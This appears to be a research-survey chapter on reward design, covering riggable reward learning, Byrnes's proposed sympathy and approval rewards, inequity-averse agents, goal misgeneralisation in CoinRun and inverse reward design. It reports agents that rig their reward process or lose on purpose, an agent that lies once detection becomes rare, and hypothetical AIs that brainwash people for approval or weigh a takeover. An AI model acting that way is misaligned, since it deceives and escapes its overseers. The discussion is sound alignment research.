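The researchers turned the example into a small grid. Money, worth 10 to a banker, lay one square north of the start, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, lay one square south. The father stood one square west and the mother two squares east. Each move reduced the reward by 0.1. The correct career was the one the mother would name. An agent that had asked neither parent counted each career as half right. The researchers trained each agent with Q-learning 1,000 times.

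When the mother always said "banker" and the father always said "doctor", the agent walked to the mother, got her fixed answer, and walked back to the money, for a total reward of 9.5. Going straight to the money would have earned 9.9. The detour was pointless whichever career was right, but the agent could claim only half the money's reward if it didn't ask first.

When both parents always said "doctor", the agent avoided them, because asking would have left it with the stethoscope, worth at most 1. By not asking, it could take the money and count half of the 10, for a score of 4.9. Its true reward was −0.1, but an observer who saw only the agent's own score would have thought it was doing very well.

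Armstrong and colleagues call a process *unriggable* if the agent can't shift the result *on average*, a weaker condition than uninfluenceability. This rules out the pointless detour but leaves other problems. When each parent was equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the agent asked the father because he was nearer. It expected a reward of 5.2, but its true reward was 2.45 because the mother disagreed with him half the time.

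In the paper's chess example, a coin toss decides which side an agent plays, and the agent is supposed to win. Before the toss, it can swap the two possible rewards so that it will be rewarded when its opponent wins. Each reward still has a probability of one half, so the average is unchanged. The agent makes the swap anyway because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

The repair ties the reward to something the agent can't affect. An agent told to maximise whatever reward is written in an envelope an hour from now has a reason to write the reward itself. If it is told to maximise what *would have been* written if nobody had switched it on, it no longer has that reason, because its own note is no evidence of what would have been written. On the grid, the repaired agent treated the mother's answer as correct whether or not it went to ask her. It went directly to the money in the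 first case and to the stethoscope in the second.

This worked because the agent knew, or could find out, what the mother would have said. The repair also conflicts with the reason for using live judgements. Armstrong and colleagues point out that a learning process that people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid that, the designer has to decide many things in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent.

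## Could human social drives make a safer reward?

People are often honest and kind when nobody can check on them. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at Astera, thinks reward designers should find out why. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025), he argues that the human brain learns from a reward function in which pain is bad and eating when hungry is good. He believes this function leads at least some people to compassion and respect for norms. If so, not every reward function produces a ruthless agent, and the principles behind the human one may be worth borrowing.

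Byrnes's proposal is for a future AI he calls brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence), which would be as versatile as a person and keep learning throughout its life. Nobody has built one, and the proposal is only a sketch. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) tested a social motive on much simpler agents in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. The motive helped the agents cooperate, but in one game they wasted much of what they had gathered.

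### Lying and getting caught

A designer who wants an honest agent might subtract reward for lying. Byrnes points out that the program can do this only when somebody detects the lie, so the agent in effect loses reward for getting caught.

Suppose an agent gains 1 for every lie and loses 5 if the lie is detected. If people catch half its lies, it loses 1.5 per lie on average and does best to be honest. If it becomes a better liar and people catch only a tenth, it gains 0.5 per lie, so lying becomes the best policy even though the designer hasn't changed the reward. With a larger penalty, the agent would just have to become a better liar before lying earned more than honesty.

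Byrnes thinks the brain gets around this because people can be rewarded or punished just by thinking. His example in *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) is a reward function that punishes the sight of a big spider. If it punished nothing else, a person could close their eyes to feel better, and would soon learn that an unseen spider is fine. He proposes that the brain also has a predictor, trained on real sightings, that triggers a real punishment at the thought of a spider nearby, so closing one's eyes doesn't help. In the same way, believing that a friend is suffering would be unpleasant even if the friend were far away.

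Some rewards, such as habituation and curiosity bonuses, already depend on the agent's internal state. Byrnes wants the reward to depend on what the agent believes about people's feelings, which is much harder to read from a trained network.

### Sympathy and approval

Byrnes proposes two rewards for an AI. *Sympathy Reward* rises when the agent thinks a friend is feeling pleasure and falls when it thinks the friend is suffering. *Approval Reward* is the special case where the other person is thinking about the agent, so it makes the agent want people to like and admire it.

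In people, Byrnes suggests, both begin with innate detectors for faces, voices, ways of walking and soft touch. The brain learns from these to recognise when it is thinking about a person, even an absent one. A circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem then turns that person's apparent feelings into reward. The reward is larger when the encounter feels important, and it changes sign if the person seems to be an enemy, so that an enemy's suffering becomes pleasant. Byrnes would leave this hostile response out of an AI by permanently setting the circuit to "friend".

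In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026), Byrnes wants both rewards because sympathy alone might produce an agent that cared only about people's pleasure, and such an agent might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. Approval Reward is supposed to prevent this through pride. People can feel a little approval by imagining how they would look to someone they admire, and Byrnes thinks this habit grows into a self-image that they try to live up to. An agent that took pride in respecting people's wishes would have a reason to reject the heroin plan even if nobody could stop it.

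To build such an agent, programmers would have to find the concepts of human feelings inside its learned model and label them, so that the reward function could react to them. Byrnes leans towards letting the agent watch many videos of people and then searching its network for those concepts. The agent would also have to talk to real people, because people in recordings can't approve of it. The programmers could use a video classifier to choose whose approval counts.

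### What is known about the circuit

We know from everyday experience that people feel sympathy and want approval. Byrnes hypothesizes in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) that a single circuit produces both. He says the hypothesis still needs experimental data, especially maps of the connections between neurons.

A reader of *Social drives 1* suggested some tests. In one, researchers would prompt people to admire and then condemn the same rival while measuring the muscles they use to smile and frown. If Byrnes is right that nobody can see a person as friend and enemy at the same instant, the two reactions should alternate. Byrnes replied that he could easily explain either result, because too many unknown steps lie between the circuit and the face. That may be true, but it means the hypothesis currently makes few testable predictions.

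Researchers also disagree about whether sympathy needs its own circuit. Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy follows from the way brains learn to predict reward. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes answers that brains can easily attach different feelings to similar things, so a person can like feta and dislike tofu. A designer might get some empathy without writing a reward for it if Millidge is right, but if Byrnes is right, any accidental empathy will fade as the agent learns that another's pain doesn't hurt it.

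Only experiments with artificial agents can show whether an AI reward based on sympathy would work, because proving Byrnes right or wrong about the brain would not settle the question.

### Guilt and envy in an apple field

Hughes and colleagues started from a 1999 model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which people dislike both having less than others and having more. They turned it into a subjective reward:

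u = r − [α/(N − 1)] Σ max(eⱼ − e, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] Σ max(e − eⱼ, 0)

r is the agent's task reward on this step, and N is the number of players. e is the agent's running total of recent rewards, and eⱼ is the same total for another player j. On each step, a player's total shrinks slightly before the new reward is added, so old rewards gradually stop counting. The sums run over all the other players. The weight α sets how heavily the agent is penalized for being behind, and β sets how heavily it is penalized for being ahead. The researchers loosely call these envy and guilt.

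Their strongest results came with the envy weight α at 5 and the guilt weight β at 0.05. With those weights, an agent that is 20 ahead of everyone loses 1 per step to guilt, as much as it earns from an apple. An agent that is 20 behind everyone loses 100 per step to envy.

Five agents played two games in which each apple was worth 1. In Cleanup, waste builds up in a river and stops apples from growing in a field some distance away. Somebody has to leave the field to clean the river, but each agent does better if the others do it. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby. An empty spot has a 5 percent chance per step of regrowing an apple if three or more apples surround it, a 0.5 percent chance if it has one neighbour, and no chance if it has none. Each agent gains by picking quickly, but if they all do, they strip the field.

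Agents that learned from the task reward alone did badly in both games. In Cleanup, when all five agents in a group were guilty, two of them learned to clean the river regularly, and the group collected far more. Envy didn't help there. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but a single envious agent among the five greatly improved the result by punishing the agents that picked too much.

Guilt and envy can change which policy is best, and Hughes and colleagues think they also help agents learn. Agents in these games have trouble connecting greed with its harm because the harm comes much later than the reward from the apples, while guilt and envy come immediately. When the researchers delayed the guilt signal in Cleanup, its benefit disappeared. The envy signal in Harvest also had to coincide with the overpicking to help. The policy that is best with an immediate signal may well remain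 best with a slightly delayed one, so these results suggest that much of the gain came from better learning.

Agents in Harvest could fine one another with a beam that took 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's. Suppose an envious agent is 10 behind one rival and level with the other three. Envy lowers its reward by 12.5 per step. If it fines the rival, it loses 1 and falls 1 behind the other three, which takes away another 3.75, but the 12.5 penalty disappears. The agent is much better off, although the group has lost 51 apples' worth of reward. Hughes and colleagues call the resulting cooperation grossly inefficient and compare it to the way people waste money on punishment in laboratory games.

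Guilty agents had a different weakness. Hughes and colleagues call them "quite exploitable", because cooperation required a whole group of them. An agent without guilt can stay among the apples while the guilty ones clean, and they have no reason, from guilt alone, to punish it.

The researchers also ran small two-player games modelled on laboratory experiments with people. Guilty agents gave away their own apples, as many people do. Envious agents pressed a button that removed the richer player's apples, though they gained none themselves.

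That envy resembles the hostile reward Byrnes would leave out, since both make another's loss pleasant. He argues that an AI could stand up to bullies without spite, using sympathy for the victims and some planning. The Harvest agents were poor at linking greed to later shortages, so they may have needed envy to act against greed, which a better planner could do without envy.

The experiment doesn't test Byrnes's idea about thoughts, because the program gave each agent's reward function the other players' true rewards. An agent could not escape guilt by ignoring those players or by believing that they were doing well.

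### Looking away

In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes acknowledges that an agent whose reward depends on its own thoughts can sometimes escape a penalty by thinking about something else. Because another's suffering is unpleasant, Sympathy Reward motivates people to relieve it, but also to avoid thinking about it. They can come to see the sufferer as an enemy, as unimportant or as less than a person, or convince themselves that the sufferer is fine. Penalizing visible lies also encourages an agent to hide something, but there it hides the lies from people, not suffering from itself. Byrnes thinks approval partly prevents this self-deception in people, because they like to see themselves as compassionate.

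An AI's sympathy can also have the wrong targets. The AI might ignore people as most people ignore bacteria, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes would tune its detectors to people specifically and rely on people to want animals treated well. Animals, and any artificial minds that can suffer, would then depend on human concern.

People could exploit a sympathetic agent by faking distress, much as a selfish player could exploit guilty players in Cleanup. An agent that wants approval could also exploit people. Byrnes imagines a very powerful AI that seeks status by brainwashing humans into adoring it and then altering their brains so they can adore it more.

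Byrnes hopes to avoid this by giving the AI the right kind of pride. His example is Bob, who might become a proud wine expert because people he admires love wine, or because he loves wine himself and so comes to admire people who know about it. The first route is risky for an AI. It will sometimes win approval without being honest, so it may learn to pursue approval and only seem honest, which leads back to sycophancy. Byrnes prefers the second route, in which he would make confusion unpleasant and understanding rewarding for the AI, and hope that it came to take pride in being honest and clear with people. He is still unsure how this works in humans, and admits that as an engineering plan it seems crazy and convoluted.

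### People have these drives and still do terrible things

Human social drives are not enough to make an agent safe, because many people who commit atrocities have them. These people are affectionate towards their friends and eager for their comrades' approval, which are the motives that Byrnes wants to copy.

Byrnes points out that some people act well. He doesn't claim that human social drives are reliable, only that some version of them must be able to produce good behaviour and that a designer can choose which version to copy. The designer could leave out spite and, unlike a teenager's parents, decide whose approval the AI seeks. In the discussion *What's your take on why Approval Reward was selected for*, he attributes sociopathy to chronically low physiological arousal. In his model, arousal also sets the strength of sympathy, so it is one setting a designer would have to get right.

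This reply depends on knowing which settings make some people better than others, and Byrnes says nobody has a detailed theory of that. He plans to look for one in personality research. Until someone finds it, the example of good people shows that a suitable reward might exist, but not how to write it.

### Power that no human has had

The desire for approval may keep people honest only because others might catch them lying. Byrnes notices that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures being caught and feeling ashamed. A powerful enough AI could make plans in which getting caught was practically impossible, so it might never picture being caught.

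He answers with cases where people care about approval they can never receive. Some try to act as Jesus or a cartoon character would want, though they couldn't brainwash a cartoon character into approving of them. He also says he worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, yet doesn't mind annoying people when he is confident he is right. He concludes that he is protecting his self-image as an honest person. He cites Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for about 30 years, as an example of someone who stayed humble in power.

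These examples make it plausible that pride can persist after the threat of exposure is gone. But they rest on introspection and a debatable judgment of one politician, who could not rewrite the minds of the people around him. Byrnes concludes only that such motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power in certain set-ups, and that this won't happen automatically.

One reader of Byrnes's notes suggested that an AI could be safe without any kindness if it disliked risk, because it would accept a modest payment rather than gamble on a takeover. Byrnes replied with an example in which an AI can either rebel, with even odds of total success or disaster, or give honest advice on stopping another company's dangerous AI. If people reject the advice, the result is the same disaster. Since the AI would like a successful rebellion at least as much as successful advice, honesty can be its better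 choice only if the advice has more than a 50 percent chance of working, however much the AI dislikes risk. The reader expected honest work to succeed almost every time, so the two disagree largely about those odds.

### Copying half of a drive

Human social drives operate alongside a human body, a childhood among other people and a lifetime at human speed. An AI would have the drives without most of these, and Byrnes agrees that the same drives might then produce different behaviour. He also thinks people understand others' feelings partly by briefly simulating them, so an AI built without spite might misread spiteful people. He suggests keeping spite at a very low level, perhaps only during training, or finding another way for the AI to recognise it.

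The strengths of the two rewards also have to match. If sympathy is too strong, the AI may pursue pleasure above everything else, perhaps by changing society's norms so gradually that it never breaks one. Byrnes argues that very weak sympathy would do nothing and very strong sympathy would override everything else, so some range in between should work. He concedes that this argument isn't conclusive. The earlier bonus for pausing at an unfamiliar object is a counterexample, because no fixed amount produced exactly one pause. The designer had to change the form of the reward, and sympathy might need the same kind of change.

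### Should an AI's values stay fixed?

Even if the drives worked at first, technology and the AI's understanding would keep changing. Byrnes's 2026 notes describe two related dilemmas about these changes.

One problem concerns the labels that train an AI's gut reactions to good and bad. Suppose those labels come from facial expressions, with a smile counting as happiness, and somebody invents an implant that makes people smile. If the labels continue to train the AI, it will learn that fitting implants is good. If the designer stops the training before the implant appears, the AI avoids that lesson, but its idea of a person also stops updating, so it may have no sensible reaction to a person whose brain has been copied onto a computer.

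The other, broader dilemma is whether to fix the AI's values or let them develop. A designer who locks in the rule that torture is bad prevents the AI from abandoning it, but also rules out some moral growth. The rule may fail anyway if the AI comes to understand minds in terms its designers never considered. If the designer lets the AI's values develop freely, nobody can predict what the AI will want.

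Byrnes finds all of these options unacceptable and has gone back and forth between them. He tentatively prefers to continue the training and let values develop, partly because human societies already live this way. But human values drift among billions of people who can resist one another, and a single very powerful AI might face no such resistance.

He would also delay some of the change. His preferred plan, though he says he hates it and expects it to fail, is to build an AI that works out how to protect the world from dangerous AI and tells people what it thinks, but doesn't act on its own. Many disruptive technologies would then arrive only after the AI had started to consider them. The problem would remain, because an AI could overturn its own understanding of the world just by thinking hard about philosophy.

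Finally, Byrnes expects an AI with foresight to protect the values that matter to it, since it could notice that a series of small changes was leading to an outcome it would hate. That helps only if its values are good to begin with, because an AI that had learned not to sympathize with some people could use the same foresight to stay that way.

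## Will a shaped reward still work after the environment changes?

Good behaviour in training shows that a reward works in the situations the agent met there. Many other rewards would have produced the same behaviour in those situations, and some of them lead to very different behaviour once the food moves or a new kind of ground appears. An agent can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is correct.

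### Two rewards that agree until the food moves

Suppose an agent starts three steps from the north-east corner of the grid and three steps from the south-west corner. Eating earns 1 and ends the episode. The food has always been in the north-east, so the designer adds a one-off bonus of 0.5 for reaching that corner. With a discount factor of 0.9, these are the best policies:

| Reward | Food in the north-east | Food in the south-west |
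|---|---|---|
| 1 for eating | Go north-east and eat | Go south-west and eat |
| 1 for eating, plus 0.5 for reaching the north-east corner | Go north-east and eat | Visit the north-east corner, then go south-west and eat |

After the move, the shaped reward makes visiting the old corner first worth more (0.81 × 0.5 + 0.9⁹, or about 0.79) than going straight to the food (0.73). Testing with the food in the north-east would not reveal this, however much of it was done. Potential-based shaping would have avoided the problem, because it leaves the best policy unchanged wherever the food is.

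Two rewards that give identical Q-values can also stop doing so when the agent's actions start to have different effects. Suppose an icy square sends the agent left or right with equal probability. One reward gives 1 either way, and another gives 3 for sliding left and −1 for sliding right. Both average 1, so their Q-values are identical. If the ice then tilts so that the agent always slides right, the first reward still gives 1, but the second gives −1.

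*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) proved that this disagreement can be arbitrarily large. For any action whose effects differ between the old environment and the new one, there is a reward that gives the same Q-values as the true reward in the old environment but gives that action any average reward we choose in the new one. The proof requires rewards that depend on where the agent ends up, and it doesn't show that a designer is likely to write such a reward. The danger is greater when a program learns the reward from data, because the true reward and the misleading one may fit the data equally well.

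### The agent that ran past the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to test whether agents can handle levels they have never seen. The agent starts at the far left and gets a reward only for reaching the coin at the far right. It dies if it touches an obstacle or enemy.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million steps, with a reward of 10 for the coin. They then put the coin in random places. The agents still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*: the agent keeps its skills in the new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the reward. Getting stuck or dying would instead have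 suggested that the agents had lost their skills.

The agents missed the coin less often than they would have if it had been invisible, so they did not ignore it completely. The researchers also examined the part of the network that estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. Its estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made that wall permeable, the agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time. It kept moving right despite the high estimates near the wall, so a designer who inspected only the estimates would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

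The reward was correct. In every training level, running to the right end earned the full reward of 10, so the updates never favored going for the coin over going right. The agent learned whichever was easier for its network and learning algorithm. This is a learning failure, but unlike the earlier ones, it doesn't reduce the reward until the coin moves, so it doesn't show up in the training scores.

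In a maze experiment by the same team, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. The training reward did not distinguish between pursuing yellow objects and pursuing lines.

In another maze, the agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers changed the mazes to have twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it could use only half of them. It behaved as if its reward included a shaping term for keys, although no one had added one.

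### How much variety is enough?

Putting the coin in a random place in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere. The problem was harder to fix in mazes. When Langosco and colleagues scattered cheese over a growing region around one corner, the agent kept relying on the corner until that region was quite large.

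In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured how rare the informative levels can be. In one of their worlds, a mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching cheese, which is usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training, the mouse ignored cheese elsewhere unless about 10 percent of the training levels placed it outside the corner. In a second world, where the cheese was usually on a dish, 1 percent was enough.

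If the cheese is outside the corner in 1 percent of levels, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 1 percent of the available reward. Training that stops within 1 percent of the best possible score can therefore produce this mouse.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried to fix this by choosing training levels according to *regret*, the gap between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets. For a mouse that always runs to the corner, regret is zero in ordinary levels and high in unusual ones, so the program keeps choosing unusual ones. In the corner world, every version of this method worked when only 1 percent of the original levels were unusual. But in a world of keys and chests, one version did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the best possible reward badly.

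The method also depends on the reward being right in the unusual levels, where a shaped reward may be wrong. Under the shaped reward in the table, an agent that goes straight to the moved food has a regret of about 0.06, so training on regret would push it towards the detour.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if two goals have the same best policies throughout training but diverge elsewhere, training may produce a capable agent that pursues the wrong one. The proof does not establish how often this happens. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents trained on one goal object or on two in succession. It notes that researchers still can't use an agent's training history to predict which goal it will pursue.

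*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes agents whose policies are decision trees that a person can read. One agent reliably crossed a grid with lava to reach a goal in the top right corner. Its tree showed that it had learned only to follow the wall and avoid stepping into lava, and it got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. By Langosco and colleagues' definition, getting stuck is a loss of skill rather than a wrong goal. Reading the tree revealed this weakness before the environment changed, but most neural networks are far harder to read.

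### Treating the written reward as a clue

In CoinRun, the reward was correct but the agent learned the wrong thing from it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) addresses the opposite case, where the reward is wrong in situations its designer never considered. In the paper's example, Alice writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She has never thought about lava, so her reward doesn't penalize it. A robot that literally optimizes this reward will drive across lava if that is the shortest way.

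Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence of what Alice wants. It assumes only that her reward leads to good behaviour in the environment she had in mind. The robot considers many candidates for the true reward, and gives each one the probability

P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

Here w lists the candidate's value for each kind of ground, and φ lists how much of each kind the robot crosses when it follows the written reward in the training environment. Their product w·φ is how good that behaviour would be if the candidate were true. P(w) is the candidate's probability before the robot sees Alice's reward, and β measures Alice's competence as a designer. Z(w) adjusts for how well all the other rewards she could have written would have done.

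The training environment contains no lava, so the entry for lava in φ is 0. A candidate that values lava at −10 therefore fits the evidence as well as one that values it at 10. The robot has learned a lot about dirt and grass, but it is as uncertain about lava as it was before.

Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose it considers lava rewards of −10, 0 and 10 equally likely, and going round would reduce its total reward by 0.4. The average reward for lava is 0, so a robot that maximises average reward drives straight across. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route that does best under the worst plausible reward. Crossing could earn it −10, so it takes the detour.

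This resembles the caution that the earlier bonus for pausing was meant to produce, but it needs no bonus. It also suits shaped rewards, because the calculation uses only the behaviour that the written reward produces in training. A bonus for approaching the food counts as evidence that the agent should reach the food, not that Alice values approaching for its own sake.

In simulated tests, robots that used this inference entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. This held even when the robots received only 50 raw numbers for each square and had no lava detector. Both kinds of robot did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that had to label every square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target, which misled the literal robots. The inference was also harder, because the behaviour to be explained depended on the classifier's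 labels, which no weighted sum of the raw numbers reproduces exactly.

The inference takes a lot of computation. Calculating Z(w) exactly means working out how the robot would behave under every reward Alice might have written, so the researchers used approximations even on a small grid. They also assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the robot can observe. If none of the candidate rewards resembles what Alice wants, the robot can't infer it.

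A robot that plans for the worst avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would stay away from a giant pot of gold. A person would probably go and look, or ask someone. The researchers expect that asking the designer will be essential, but their robots didn't ask.

### A reward that expects change

Singh and colleagues found rewards that suited a changing world by testing thousands of candidates. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2020), Zheng, Oh and colleagues replaced that search with a neural network that learns to produce the reward. At each step, the network takes in everything that has happened in the agent's life so far and outputs a number, which is the only reward the agent learns from. After every few updates to the agent, the program adjusts the network in a way that should increase the agent's task reward over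 its whole life. Each life starts with a new, untrained agent, so only the reward network retains what was learned in earlier lives.

In one test, the agent could collect objects called A, B and C. B was always worth −0.5. Of A and C, one was worth 1 and the other −1, and these values swapped every 250 episodes in a life of 1,000 episodes. Agents with the learned reward recovered from each swap faster than agents that learned directly from the task reward. A few episodes before a swap, the learned reward turned negative for collecting the object that was still worth 1. The agent began to act more randomly, so it was less fixed on that object when the values changed.

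This is a favourable result, but the reward network was trained on lifetimes that all followed the same timetable. Zheng and colleagues describe what it learned as regularly repeated change. If a swap came at episode 300 instead, the network might needlessly discourage a good choice around episode 250. It could still respond after the late swap, because it takes the agent's history as input, but it would no longer have the advantage of anticipating the change.

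The reward did carry over to some new conditions. It helped agents with reversed controls (left swapped with right, and up with down), agents that could also move diagonally, and agents that used a different learning algorithm. This worked because the reward depended on what the agent reached, not which action it took. Policies transferred directly did badly when the controls changed. With the original controls, though, one of them did better than agents using the learned reward, which have to train from scratch.

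The learned reward could mislead the agent after a new kind of change. In another test, the values of A and C varied from life to life, but B was never worth more than 0, and the network learned to give negative reward for approaching B. If B suddenly became the most valuable object, avoiding it could remain the agent's best policy under the learned reward, because the agent learns only from the network's output. The agent might then never collect B and discover its new value. This is a prediction from how the reward works, and Zheng and colleagues didn't design the reward for such a world.

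The other methods have similar limits. Training on regret covers only the levels that a program can generate. Inverse reward design can handle lava that nobody mentioned only by avoiding it, and only if the lava's features differ from those of safe ground.

### What a review of driving rewards found

Some faults in a reward can be spotted before anyone trains an agent. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) develops eight checks for such faults and applies them to rewards from 19 papers on self-driving cars. The team studied ten of those papers in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers.

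One way to find unsafe shaping is to ask whether each reward term measures an outcome, such as arriving or crashing, or rewards a way of achieving one, such as keeping to the middle of the lane. Terms of the second kind are shaping, even if the designer doesn't call them that. The next step is to check whether the designer used a method with a known guarantee, such as potential-based shaping, or has another good argument that the term is safe.

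By this test, 13 of the 19 papers used shaping, and two more arguably did. The rewards encouraged cars to overtake, steer straight or stay in their lane. A penalty for changing lanes may do no harm on an empty road, but it discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. The team studied eight of the 13 papers in detail, and none of the eight separated the shaping from the task reward or discussed a guarantee. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what counts as shaping takes some judgement.

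Another check compares a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked. Everyone would prefer the car to stay parked, but of the nine rewards that allowed the calculation, seven gave the crash a higher score.

A reward can pass this check in one setting and fail it in another. Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 10 for a crash that ends the trip. On a 10-kilometre trip, crashing halfway scores 5 − 10 = −5, which is worse than the 0 for staying parked. On a 40-kilometre trip, crashing halfway scores 20 − 10 = 10, which is better than staying parked. A designer who tested only short trips would miss the problem.

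Knox and colleagues also calculated how often a car would have to crash before each reward favoured leaving it parked. In the example, a crash subtracts as much reward as 10 kilometres of driving adds, so the reward favours driving as long as the car crashes less than once every 10 kilometres. Even the strictest of the nine published rewards favoured driving until the car crashed 2,000 times as often as the team's rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

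Designers may choose such small penalties because a car that still drives badly can learn from a large penalty that staying still is best. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper size as the car's driving improves.

The designer can extend the two-trip check to score the whole reward. People rank a set of trips, and the designer counts how many pairs the reward puts in the same order. Five trips make ten pairs, so one disagreement gives a score of 90 percent. The score doesn't measure how serious a disagreement is, and the one wrong pair might be the crash and the parked car. Still, Skalse and colleagues note that learning algorithms often stop short of the best policy, so the reward should also rank the lesser policies correctly.

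The review also found that all eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent behaved well. This tunes the reward to one learning algorithm, one length of training and one environment, and nobody knows what it will do if any of these change. The review covers only papers up to about 2020, so it can't show how common these faults are now.

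CoinRun's reward would pass the checks for shaping and for ranking, because it has no shaping terms and ranks any run that collects the coin above any run that misses it. A designer therefore has to test the trained agent as well as the reward.

### A test for the moving-food agent

Dubey and colleagues' agent with habituation and comparison did well when its food moved every 1,250 steps. Before relying on the same reward in a different environment, a designer could test it as follows.

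The designer should first record the task reward separately from the subjective reward and judge the agent only by the task reward. The total over the agent's lifetime can hide a slow recovery, so the designer should also record how many steps the agent takes to find the food each time it moves.

The designer should then remove the reward's habituation term, its comparison term, and finally both. Each time, the designer should retune the agent, including its discount factor and starting Q-values, which can have the same effects as those terms. The designer should use new grids for the final comparison of the agents.

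The timing of the move should vary as well. The food could move at irregular intervals, once near the end of the agent's life, or not at all. If an agent does well only when the food moves every 1,250 steps, its settings suit that particular schedule. The kind of change should also vary. The designer might close a gap in a wall, or remove the poison from a square to see whether the agent ever goes back there.

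Moving the food after learning stops is a separate test. An agent that observes only its own position will fail it. If the agent can see the food, the designer can train versions of it with the food in an unusual place in none, 1 percent or 10 percent of episodes to find out how much variety the agent needs.

Layouts are most informative when the task reward and the subjective reward favour different behaviour. The best agent with both motives had enough habituation to lower its effective discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9. Suppose it is standing on food worth 1 per step in one corner of an open 7×7 grid, and food worth 3 per step appears in the opposite corner, 12 steps away. Going there is worth 3 × 0.99¹² ≈ 2.66 times as much as staying under the task reward, but only 3 × 0.9¹² ≈ 0.85 times as much under the subjective reward, so the policy that maximises subjective reward is to stay. Six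 steps on the better food would make up for the reward missed during the walk.

If the agent stays put in this test, it may not have found the larger meal. The grid is small enough that the designer can calculate the exact best policy under each reward, and so check whether the shaping changed the best policy or the agent failed to learn it.

For an agent that can see, the designer should also test features that always appeared together in training by separating them, one pair at a time, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin and the wall. For example, the food might appear away from its usual corner or in a different colour. The designer should do many of these runs and have someone watch them. Even after 100 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3 percent.

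A designer who changes the reward after a failed test is starting to tune it to that test, which is the trial and error that Knox and colleagues warn about. Designers should therefore hold back at least one kind of environmental change for testing until the reward is final.
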